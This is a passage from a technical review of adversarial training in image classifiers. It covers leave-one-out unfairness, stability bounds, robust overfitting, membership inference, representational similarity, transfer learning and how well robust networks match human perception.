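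Removing a training example may act somewhat like changing the random seed. Even with the same seed, a program that shuffles 799 examples instead of 800 can put them in a completely different order, which changes the batches. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) compared a Fashion-MNIST network with 500 others, each trained without one example. For at least one test image, all 500 gave a different answer from the original. Since removing any of these examples changed the answer, no single example can be responsible, and the original answer was probably an accident of that training run.

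*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) examined how removing each training example changes a network's predictions. In one experiment, these effects had a correlation of only 0.043 between different initial weights. They also depended heavily on batch size. In most of the datasets that Black and colleagues tested, however, removing an example caused only about half as much disagreement as changing the seed.

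To measure one example's effect, researchers have to train many times with it and many times without it. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) explains that the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the precision required. If a person's chance of approval is near 50%, measuring the effect of one removal with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 200 runs with the example and 200 without. Researchers can reduce the computation by training each network on a random part of the data and comparing the networks that saw an example with those that didn't. Every run then provides information about all the examples.

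However, the average effect of removing a training example does not show how much that effect varies between runs. *f-INE* (2025) describes two harmful examples. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the other raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. Their average effects are equal, but removing the first is better for someone who retrains only once, and removing the second is better for someone who picks the best of many runs.

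### Making predictions more consistent

The most direct remedy is to train several networks and take a vote of their predictions. Black and colleagues' selective ensembles also abstain when the vote is too close, using the same statistical test as randomized smoothing. With two candidate answers and a 5% significance level, the leading answer needs 9 of 10 votes or 15 of 20. An ensemble of five networks always abstains, because even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

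In their tests, ensembles of ten or more networks never gave contradictory answers, whether the networks differed by seed or by one removed example. With 20 networks trained from different seeds, the ensembles abstained on 2.4% of Adult, 1.4% of Seizure and 16.5% of German Credit. The theoretical guarantee is weaker. If the ensembles abstain at a rate of at most $\beta$ and the significance level is $\alpha$, two of them differ with probability at most $2(\alpha+\beta)$, or about 15% on Adult. A lender would also need another way to decide the roughly one in six German Credit applications on which the ensembles abstain.

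Bagging averages the class probabilities of networks trained on random subsets of the data. If every subset contains half of the examples, only about half of the networks train on any one example, which limits its effect. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) proves that bagging makes the output of any learning algorithm stable if the output stays within a fixed range. As with smoothing, stable probabilities don't guarantee a stable label when two classes are nearly tied.

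Soloff and colleagues therefore replace the usual choice of the most probable label with a rule that returns more than one label when the probabilities are close. With two classes and their tolerance of 0.05, it returns both labels if the probabilities differ by less than 3.5 points, as with 51% and 49%. They call two answers contradictory only if they have no label in common. With $n$ training examples, $L$ classes, tolerance $t$ and subsets of half the data, the share of removals that lead to a contradictory answer is at most

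$$\frac{1-1/L}{t^2(n-1)}.$$

For Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 training examples and ten classes, this is 0.6%. For a dataset the size of German Credit it is 25%, which is little protection. They tested the method on Fashion-MNIST with 1,000 subsets and 500 removals:

| Method | Only the correct label returned | Average number of labels | Contradictory removals, worst test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, most probable label | 87.9% | 1.000 | 100% |
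| One network, new rule | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| Bagging, most probable label | 89.3% | 1.000 | 96.6% |
| Bagging, new rule | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

Only the combination solved the problem, and it was slightly more accurate than a single network. The guarantee is weaker than zero LUF, which covers the worst case over all removals. With a limit of 0.6%, there could be up to 360 training examples whose individual removal would change the prediction for some image.

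*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), a defense against training-data tampering, can ensure for many inputs that removing one training example won't change the prediction. It divides the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each and takes a vote. Each example reaches only one network, so removing it can change only one vote and cannot overturn a lead of three or more. If the training of each network is deterministic, people whose predictions have such a lead have a leave-one-out unfairness (LUF) of exactly zero. The drawback is that each network learns from only a small fraction of the data.

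Differential privacy limits LUF by definition, but it can make predictions depend more on the random seed. Private training methods add random noise, and Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, retrained such models thousands of times on identical data. One patient in a mammography dataset was 56 and had a malignant tumour. With weak privacy ($\epsilon=2.5$), the paper's figures imply that about 84% of the models classified the tumour as malignant. With strong privacy ($\epsilon=0.5$), only 58% did. At that setting, removing any other patient from the training data can shift the 58% by at most 24 points. This patient's LUF is therefore fairly low, but two models trained on the same data would classify the tumour differently almost half the time.

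A decision can therefore be arbitrary despite low LUF if the learning rule is random. Kulynych and colleagues point out that drawing each hiring decision at random might at least be fair to equally qualified candidates, but private training draws its noise once, and the resulting model applies the same accidental rule to everyone.

They also discuss an argument against too much consistency. If every lender's model rejects the same people, those people can't get a loan anywhere, but if the models differ, someone rejected by one lender may be accepted by another. This argument is somewhat persuasive for loans and jobs, but hardly at all for medical diagnosis.

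Inconsistency also makes abuse possible. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes how a company could train many equally plausible models and deploy the one that gives a chosen person the outcome the company wants. Each of these models could pass an accuracy check. Existing methods for proving how a model was trained would not expose the scheme, because they certify only that an honest training run could have produced the model, and the deployed model did come from such a run.

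## Why adversarial training relies more on single examples

Smaller batches may explain part of the rise in leave-one-out unfairness that Black and Fredrikson found after adversarial training. But adversarial training also changes what a network has to learn around each example and how quickly two nearly identical training runs diverge.

### A ball around every example

Standard training rewards the right answer only at each training example, while adversarial training rewards it everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the example. This region is called a ball, although under $\ell_\infty$ it is a cube.

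Suppose a lender gives each applicant a single number between 0 and 1. The training set contains rejected applicants at 0.20 and 0.40 and, unusually, an approved one at 0.30. The perturbation budget is 0.04.

- A standard model fits all three examples even if it approves only applicants between 0.299 and 0.301.
- A robust model has to approve everyone from 0.26 to 0.34.
- If the lender removes the applicant at 0.30, both retrained models will probably reject everyone between 0.20 and 0.40. Decisions then change over a stretch at least 0.08 wide for the robust model, but perhaps only 0.002 wide for the standard one.

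The budget sets only a minimum width for the region around each training example. A standard model that copies the nearest example would approve everyone from 0.25 to 0.35, so it is already robust at this budget. The argument therefore works only if standard networks leave narrow regions around their training examples. Standard image networks do, at least in some directions. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) report in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that a standard CIFAR-10 network classified all of its training images correctly, but none of them after an attack at 8/255. An adversarially trained network still classified 96% of its attacked training images correctly.

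With a budget above 0.05, the balls in the lending example overlap, so no model can give the right answer throughout all three. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) uses this threshold as the limit of robust memorization, which means fitting the whole ball around every training example. At a budget of 0.06, the balls around 0.20 and 0.30 both cover the range from 0.24 to 0.26, so removing either example can determine the model's label there.

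The geometry does less to explain why predictions change for other people. Two different photographs nearly always differ by more than 8/255 in at least one of their 3,072 values, so hardly any test image lies inside a training image's ball. If removing a training example changes these predictions, it must change the network's answers well beyond that example's ball.

### Why training runs drift apart

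In the theory of algorithmic stability, a learning rule is uniformly stable if changing one training example hardly changes the expected loss on any input, where the expectation is over random choices in training. A stable rule has a small generalization gap, the difference between its average loss on new data and on the training data.

Stability proofs usually assume a smooth loss, so that two networks with nearly equal weights get nearly equal updates. The worst-case loss is not smooth even in a linear model with a single weight $w$, where the attack adds $\varepsilon|w|$ to the loss. The slope of that term is $-\varepsilon$ for negative weights and $+\varepsilon$ for positive ones. Models with weights of −0.001 and 0.001 are almost identical, but the worst attack pushes the input up for one and down for the other, so their gradients differ by $2\varepsilon$.

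In 2021, Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, showed that adversarial training can be unstable for this reason even when the ordinary loss is smooth. Their bound was the same for a tiny budget as for a large one. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, derived one that depends on the budget:

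$$\text{generalization gap}\;\le\;L\Big(2L_z\varepsilon+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)\alpha T.$$

$n$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha$ the step size and $T$ the number of training steps. $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $L_z$ bounds how fast the gradient used to update the weights changes with the input. The proof compares two training runs with the same random choices.

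1. At each step, the chance of drawing the example that differs is $1/n$. The two updates can then move the weights up to $2L\alpha$ further apart, which adds $2L\alpha/n$ on average.
2. Otherwise both runs draw the same example. With a smooth, convex loss and small steps, this would not increase the distance between them. But the worst attack can differ between the two sets of weights, and this adds up to $2L_z\varepsilon\alpha$.
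3. After $T$ steps, the weights are at most $(2L_z\varepsilon+2L/n)\alpha T$ apart on average. Multiplying by $L$ converts this distance into a difference in loss.

When $\varepsilon=0$, the bound reduces to the known bound for standard training. With $L=L_z=1$, $\varepsilon=8/255$ and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the first term in the brackets is 0.063 and the second, the only one that shrinks with more data, is 0.00004.

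The $\varepsilon$ term comes from steps in which both runs see the same example, so it describes how adversarial training can amplify any small difference between runs, whichever example caused it. Changing the random seed could have much the same effect as changing an example.

The bound is a worst case and may be far above the real gap. The version above assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is not true of deep networks, but Xiao and colleagues prove a similar result without convexity. They also show that for some losses the weights separate by an amount that grows with $\varepsilon\sqrt T$, so no proof could remove the dependence on the budget.

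Later work has mostly refined these results. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes that the TRADES loss isn't smooth either. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) gives bounds that account for the data distribution. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) covers training spread over a network of cooperating learners, and its bound again grows with the budget and the number of steps.

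*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* attributes the instability instead to the sign function in PGD. If one pixel's gradient is 0.001 in one run and −0.001 in the other, the sign function produces full-sized attack steps in opposite directions. If this is the main cause, some of the instability comes from the particular attack rather than from robust training in general.

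### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often get worse on new images when they are trained for a long time, while standard networks usually don't. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that accuracy on attacked test images peaks shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

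| Dataset and budget | Best accuracy under attack | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| House numbers, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
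| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The best figures slightly overstate performance because the researchers used the test set to pick the peak. TRADES and single-step adversarial training also overfitted. More gradual learning-rate schedules smoothed the curves but didn't prevent the decline.

The decline depends on the budget, as the theory suggests. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a severe decline on CIFAR-10 at larger budgets and a much milder one at 2/255. When Xiao and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, accuracy under attack also fell faster at larger budgets.

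Robust overfitting shows that a network fits its training set in ways that don't generalize to new images, but not how much any one training example matters.

### Memorized examples

Researchers can test whether a network can memorize by giving the training images random labels. Other images don't help to predict a random label, so the network has to store it. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, ran this test on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy, even under attack, but PGD training failed to learn the random labels. PGD training succeeded when the researchers started with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones, which shows that the network had enough capacity. They traced the original failure to unstable gradients, and their analysis contains the same kind of $2\varepsilon$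 term as the stability bound.

Dong and colleagues suspect that memorization also causes robust overfitting when the labels are correct. Some images lie close to the decision boundary, yet training pushes the network towards full confidence even on their worst perturbed versions. Late in training, the network memorizes these hard examples. Largely the same examples were hard for two networks trained from different seeds (a rank correlation of 0.85), so the difficulty seems to come from the data.

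In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what such examples contribute. They ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. An adversarially trained network could reach 100% accuracy under attack on the 5,000 hardest images if it had trained on them, but scored 0% if it hadn't. It did well on the 5,000 easiest even without training on them.

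Leaving the 10,000 hardest images out of adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked test images from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Leaving out the 10,000 easiest lowered accuracy under attack to 49.7%. Hard examples alone are also nearly useless for robust training. A network adversarially trained on only the 10,000 hardest images had 8.7% accuracy under attack, below the 10% expected from guessing, while a standard network trained on the same images reached 77.6% clean accuracy.

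The ranking selects images that networks get wrong until they have memorized them, which makes the contrast between 100% and 0% less surprising. The comparison also can't show that standard training memorizes less, because both networks were adversarially trained. Lee and colleagues removed thousands of images at once, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that a group of related examples can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

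### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether an example was in the training set. Song and colleagues guessed "member" whenever the network's confidence in the correct label exceeded a threshold, using either the clean image or an adversarially perturbed version. Half of the images they tested were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for whichever version gave more accurate guesses.

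| Training budget | Attacked training images classified correctly | Attacked test images classified correctly | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (attacked at 8/255) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.4% |
| 2/255 | 99.99% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| 4/255 | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 8/255 | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

Evidence from membership inference partly overlaps with evidence from robust overfitting. At 8/255, the network correctly classifies 96.1% of members' attacked images and 46.6% of non-members', so an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the classification is correct would be right about 74.7% of the time. Nearly all of the 75.7% therefore comes from the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. At 2/255, the same rule would be right only 59% of the time, so the confidence values add more information there.

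Networks trained with three methods that produce provable guarantees fitted a small dataset of faces closely, and guesses about whether an image was in the training set were right up to 76.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for a standard network. On Fashion-MNIST, networks trained with these methods fitted the training set poorly, and the guesses were right at most 52.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the standard network. Yet one of these Fashion-MNIST networks classified 78.4% of attacked test images correctly, compared with 68.1% for the PGD-trained network. A network can thus be robust without exposing its training data. The exposure seems to come from fitting the balls of perturbed inputs around training examples much better than those around new examples.

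Recent work still relies on these findings. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, offers greater memorization as one explanation for the leak, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 experiments as evidence for it. The evidence is less clear for attacks that reconstruct recognizable training data, such as a face. Earlier research found that more robust models tended to leak more to these attacks, but adversarially trained models leaked far less than their robustness predicted. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes this exception and argues that the trade-off between privacy and robustness holds more widely when the attacks are adaptive.

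### More data, averaging and early stopping

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training when robust accuracy on held-out data peaks. Rice and colleagues found that ordinary PGD training, stopped early, matched the published result for TRADES. Most other remedies did no better than early stopping. The exception was adding unlabelled images, which produced better networks at some points in training, although accuracy fluctuated widely from one point to the next.

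More data helps, but the stability bound doesn't explain why, since its $\varepsilon$ term doesn't shrink with $n$. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) says the cause of robust overfitting is still debated, but reports that large amounts of extra data, real or generated, significantly improve both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. For their scaling-law experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues generated so many images that the network saw each one only once, which leaves little opportunity to memorize any of them. However, the experiments measured test performance, not the effect of removing an image.

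Weight averaging uses the average of a network's weights over the course of training instead of the final weights. In Xiao and colleagues' theory it halves the bound, because two runs that drift steadily apart are on average only half as far apart as at the end. Dong and colleagues compared several remedies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
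|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.7% | 41.8% |
| PGD with softened labels | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| PGD with weight averaging and distillation | 50.4% | 49.8% |
| PGD with a penalty for departing from earlier predictions | 50.6% | 49.6% |

Dong and colleagues proposed the last method, which discourages the network from becoming fully confident about hard examples late in training. Weight averaging combined with distillation also nearly closed the gap, but the table doesn't show the effect of weight averaging alone. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

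Changing the training objective may also prevent robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains against an attacker that directly tries to cause misclassification, instead of one that increases the usual training loss. Robust overfitting disappeared in its experiments. This suggests that robust overfitting comes from the usual form of adversarial training and is not an unavoidable consequence of robustness.

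### Do these effects explain leave-one-out unfairness?

The experiments show that adversarial training at common budgets often overfits and can make membership inference much easier. Both effects are consistent with the rise in leave-one-out unfairness, but none of these studies measured all three in the same networks or showed that one causes another.

Song and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-10 training images, one from each class, retrained the network and recorded how much its confidence on those ten images changed. Over six rounds, covering 60 images, confidence changed more in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. However, they removed the images in groups and retrained only once per group. If adversarial training varies more from run to run, as the stability theory allows, some of the difference may come from that variation rather than from the missing images.

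They also measured a different kind of dependence. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates an example's influence on its own prediction (memorization) from its influence on the predictions for other examples (cross-influence). Leave-one-out unfairness for a new applicant involves only cross-influence, so a network could memorize every hard example and still make the same predictions for everyone else when one of those examples is removed from training.

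A direct test would be to train networks at several perturbation budgets, with the same batch size and many random seeds, and measure the effect of leaving out single examples both when accuracy under attack peaks and at the end of training. If leave-one-out unfairness rose after the peak, and softened labels or extra data reduced it along with the overfitting, memorization would be a likely cause. If it was already high at the peak, and changing the seed altered as many predictions as removing an example, the better explanation would be that training amplifies small differences between runs.

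## How alike robust models are, and how well their features transfer

By several measures, robust networks of different designs are more alike internally than standard ones, and their features are often more useful for new tasks. However, when Black and Fredrikson retrained networks without one training example, more predictions usually changed in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones.

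### Comparing the representations of two networks

Researchers can't compare two networks unit by unit, because the networks may store the same information in different units. The most widely used alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. One passes the same images through both networks and records the outputs of a chosen layer in two matrices, $R$ and $R'$, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

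$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Reordering the units, or rotating or rescaling a whole representation, leaves it unchanged.

CKA can overestimate similarity when different features tend to occur together. In the blog post *a better index of similarity*, Haydn Jones imagines one network with a unit that detects cat ears and another with a unit that detects cat tails. With one unit per network, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' activations. If there are four photographs of cats and four of birds, and all the cat photographs show ears but only three show tails, the CKA is 0.6, although the networks detect different parts of the animal.

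### Robust networks of different designs

*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) separated such features with the inversion procedure that Ilyas and colleagues had used to build their robustified training set. Changing a photograph of a toucan until the tail-detecting network represents it as a cat gives the toucan a cat's tail but not a cat's ears, so the ear-detecting network doesn't respond. Computing CKA on many such images measures how much another network relies on the same features as the network used to make them.

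For nine ImageNet architectures, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted ones. Similarity on the inverted photographs increased as the networks became more robust. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, so studying one could reveal a lot about the others. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) proposed the same measure at about the same time in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, and also found that adversarial training made different architectures more alike on CIFAR-10.

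The inversion procedure may account for part of this result. Inverting a standard network usually changes the toucan only faintly, so a second network still classifies it as a toucan and the similarity is low. Inverting a robust network adds visible parts of a cat, which any competent classifier could recognise. The rise in similarity may therefore show that robust networks use visible features, but not that they all use the same ones. This would also explain why Jones and colleagues found that making a network more robust increased its similarity even to standard networks.

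Comparing models on ordinary photographs avoids this problem, but the results are mixed. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared up to seven architectures on each of three datasets, using CKA and three other similarity measures. On ImageNet, all four measures rose with the $\ell_2$ budget used in training. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only one of them rose significantly. With inverted images, similarity rose on all three datasets.

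*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measured the similarity between models, focusing on information relevant to classification. Nine adversarially trained ImageNet models had an average similarity of 0.69 to one another despite their different architectures, and were much less similar to standard models. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* reports that adversarial training also makes supervised and self-supervised networks more similar. But these comparisons rely on adversarial training, so they can't show whether networks made robust in other ways would converge too.

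### Clean and attacked images, layer by layer

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used CKA to compare each layer's representations of clean and attacked images. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and on two small subsets of ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.

In standard networks, the two sets of representations were very similar in the early layers, up to the first third of the network on the ImageNet subsets, but the similarity fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In robust networks, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. The attack on a standard network thus starts as a small disturbance and grows from layer to layer. The interference hypothesis predicts this growth, but other explanations of adversarial examples could predict it too.

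Standard and robust networks of the same architecture represented even clean images very differently, and attacks transferred poorly between the two kinds of network. Images that Cianfarani and colleagues made to fool a wide standard network on CIFAR-10 cut two narrower standard networks' accuracy to 15% and 4%, but robust networks still classified 82–88% of them correctly. Images made to fool a wide robust network left standard networks with 73–79% accuracy and the other robust networks with 63–64%.

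Distant layers were also much more similar to each other in robust networks, and this similarity grew with the perturbation budget. Cianfarani and colleagues interpret this as a lack of specialisation, which arises because the harder task uses more of the network's capacity.

The late layers were also the least stable during training. Early layers came close to their final state within ten passes through the CIFAR-10 data, but later layers could change abruptly from one pass to the next, particularly in adversarial training with a large perturbation budget. After about 30 passes, the loss on attacked validation images began to rise, and the late layers moved away from their earlier representations while the early ones hardly changed. This robust overfitting therefore seems to occur mainly in the late layers.

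### Similar representations with different predictions

Networks with similar representations can still make different predictions. Klabunde and colleagues found that, on ordinary ImageNet photographs, robust networks agreed on fewer predictions as the training budget increased, even though their representations became more alike.

Lower accuracy accounts for some of the disagreement, because two wrong answers can easily differ when there are 1,000 classes. But the models could still have agreed much more often. At a budget of 3, the ResNet-18 was right on 53.1% of photographs and the ResNet-50 on 62.8%, which allows agreement on up to 90.3%. Agreement rose with robustness when measured relative to the lowest and highest values that the accuracies allow. Klabunde and colleagues give this little weight because the lowest value assumes an unlikely pattern of errors.

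The researchers traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the representation into class scores. When two robust networks disagreed on photographs, their representations of those photographs were about as similar as their representations of the rest, and slightly more similar by three of the four measures. When the researchers trained new final layers on the existing representations, most pairs of networks agreed more often than the original robust networks or the standard ones, although the new versions were less accurate and less robust. They report this only for robust networks, so some of the increase in agreement might come from retraining the final layers in the same simple way, whatever the representation.

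Two networks can have identical representations and still disagree. Suppose the last hidden layer of both has the same two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, whose values are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. One network answers "yes" when $h_1+0.1h_2>0$ and the other when $h_1-0.1h_2>0$. Their CKA is exactly 1, yet they give different answers for 6.3% of inputs, all of them close to the two boundaries.

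CKA can also miss differences within a representation. Cianfarani and colleagues note that earlier work showed one can delete components that matter for accuracy without noticeably lowering CKA. For example, if one unit has a standard deviation of 10 and an unrelated unit has a standard deviation of 1, deleting the second leaves a CKA of 0.99995 with the original, even if the classifier's prediction depends entirely on the deleted unit.

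This suggests how robust networks can have similar internal representations and still depend heavily on single training examples. CKA summarises a whole set of inputs, and the largest differences between them dominate the score. Leave-one-out unfairness counts the people close enough to a decision boundary for their prediction to change when it moves. Black and Fredrikson also counted a person as affected if any of up to 100 retrained networks gave a different prediction from the original. If each of 100 retrained networks changed only 0.2% of predictions, but always for different people, 20% of people would be affected.

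That interpretation hasn't been tested. Klabunde and colleagues compared different architectures trained on the same data, while Black and Fredrikson removed examples but didn't compare representations. To test it directly, one could retrain a robust network without one example, measure the CKA between the two versions, and give both the same newly trained final layer. If most of the changed predictions reverted, the instability would come mainly from the final layer.

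### Using robust features for new tasks

In transfer learning, a network trained on one large dataset is the starting point for another task. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested transfer from ImageNet networks to 12 other image datasets. They either kept the network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its penultimate layer, or continued training the whole network on the new data. The table shows accuracy on clean images for six of the datasets, using the best architecture and, for robust networks, the best $\ell_2$ training budget.

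| New dataset | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Whole network, standard | Whole network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

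Robust networks did about as well as standard ones or better on all 12 datasets, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. The advantage was large on the two CIFAR datasets when the features were kept fixed, but mostly about a point or less when the whole network was retrained. Robust networks were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects in photographs.

The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other new datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how much the classes differ. If two kinds of aircraft differ by a detail with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5, a network trained to ignore changes of up to size 3 may have discarded that detail, while a network trained with a budget of 0.1 can still use it.

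Image resolution matters for the same reason. Using a 32 × 32 CIFAR photograph with an ImageNet network requires enlarging it to about 224 × 224. Each original pixel then covers roughly 49 new ones, and the $\ell_2$ distance between any two photographs grows about sevenfold. A budget of 3 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to about 0.43 on the original. When the researchers shrank all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again, the relationship between budget and accuracy became almost the same as for CIFAR. This supports their explanation, though shrinking a photograph also destroys fine detail that a standard network might have used.

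Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy still transferred better when the perturbation budget stayed the same. Across six architectures trained with a budget of 3, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer, compared with 79% for standard networks. Salman and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy and robustness each improve transfer, even though increasing one tends to reduce the other. A preference for shape over texture doesn't seem to be enough to explain why robust networks transfer well, because networks trained on repainted photographs to encourage that preference transferred less well than robust ones on every dataset they compared.

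### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people see the same thing in images that a network treats as the same (*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*). This is the converse of robustness, which requires a network to give the same answer for images that people see as the same. A classifier that looks only at average brightness could withstand small attacks and still fail this test, because it could treat a grey rectangle and a photograph of a cat as the same.

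A model metamer is an image made by starting from random noise and changing it until a chosen stage of the network responds almost exactly as it does to a natural photograph. Because all later stages depend only on that one, the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

For all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, human recognition of metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance for the last stages. Many of these last-stage metamers looked like noise. Neither self-supervised training nor training on repainted photographs to reduce reliance on texture solved the problem.

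People recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks significantly more often in both architectures tested. But in every network, metamers from the late stages were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. The real gap may be larger than the measured one, because people can sometimes choose correctly among 16 categories even when an image is badly distorted. Similar experiments with networks that recognise spoken words gave broadly the same results.

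This is stronger evidence than the inverted images that Engstrom and colleagues judged by eye, because it measures what people recognise. Favouring smooth images when generating a standard network's metamers made them easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more.

The amount of robustness mattered little to how recognisable a network's metamers were. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and the recognisability of final-stage metamers had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks differed from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust without adversarial training. One blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with filters modelled on the visual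 cortex and adds noise during training. People recognised the blurring network's metamers much more often, mainly those from intermediate stages.

Here, the training method and the architecture seem to matter more than robustness itself. Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't give the same benefit either. Randomized smoothing might perform differently, because it often uses much larger noise and averages over many noisy copies of the input.

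Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those of adversarially trained ones. The metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones people recognised. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some peculiarities of individual networks. This would help explain why robust networks look more alike on inverted images and why people find those images easier to understand.

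### Predicting what people see

If robust networks respond to features that people use, their gradients should indicate how to change what a person sees. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 to design small changes to photographs, then asked people to choose among nine categories. The changes designed with robust networks strongly disrupted people's choices. The test is demanding because the researchers used no human judgements to design the changes, and because the network must both classify the original photograph and predict how a change will affect people's choices.

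Bartoldson and colleagues found that images that fool the best robust classifiers often fool people as well. In other research they cite, people relied on only part of the range of spatial frequencies (levels of detail) that networks used, so some attacks on networks may alter detail that people use too. They also cite successful attacks on primate neurons, and argue that making networks more like people would not by itself make them fully robust.

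Nor does robustness guarantee that a network will categorise images as people do, as Reznik and colleagues concluded.

Robust networks can also help judge how similar two images look, which pixel norms do poorly. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested this with CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and captions in the same space. People see a reference image and two alternatives and choose the alternative that looks more like the reference. The model's choice is the alternative whose representation is closer to that of the reference. Adversarial training on ImageNet made CLIP's image encoder significantly better at predicting people's choices, without training on such judgements. It also made the similarity scores harder to attack. Convolutional encoders often did better than transformers.

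These gains in predicting some human judgements don't always make a network a better model of the brain. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, the nine adversarially trained models were no closer than standard ones to recordings from V4 and inferior temporal cortex, two areas that macaques use to recognise objects. Feather and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how well a vision network predicts activity in such areas and how easily people recognise its metamers.
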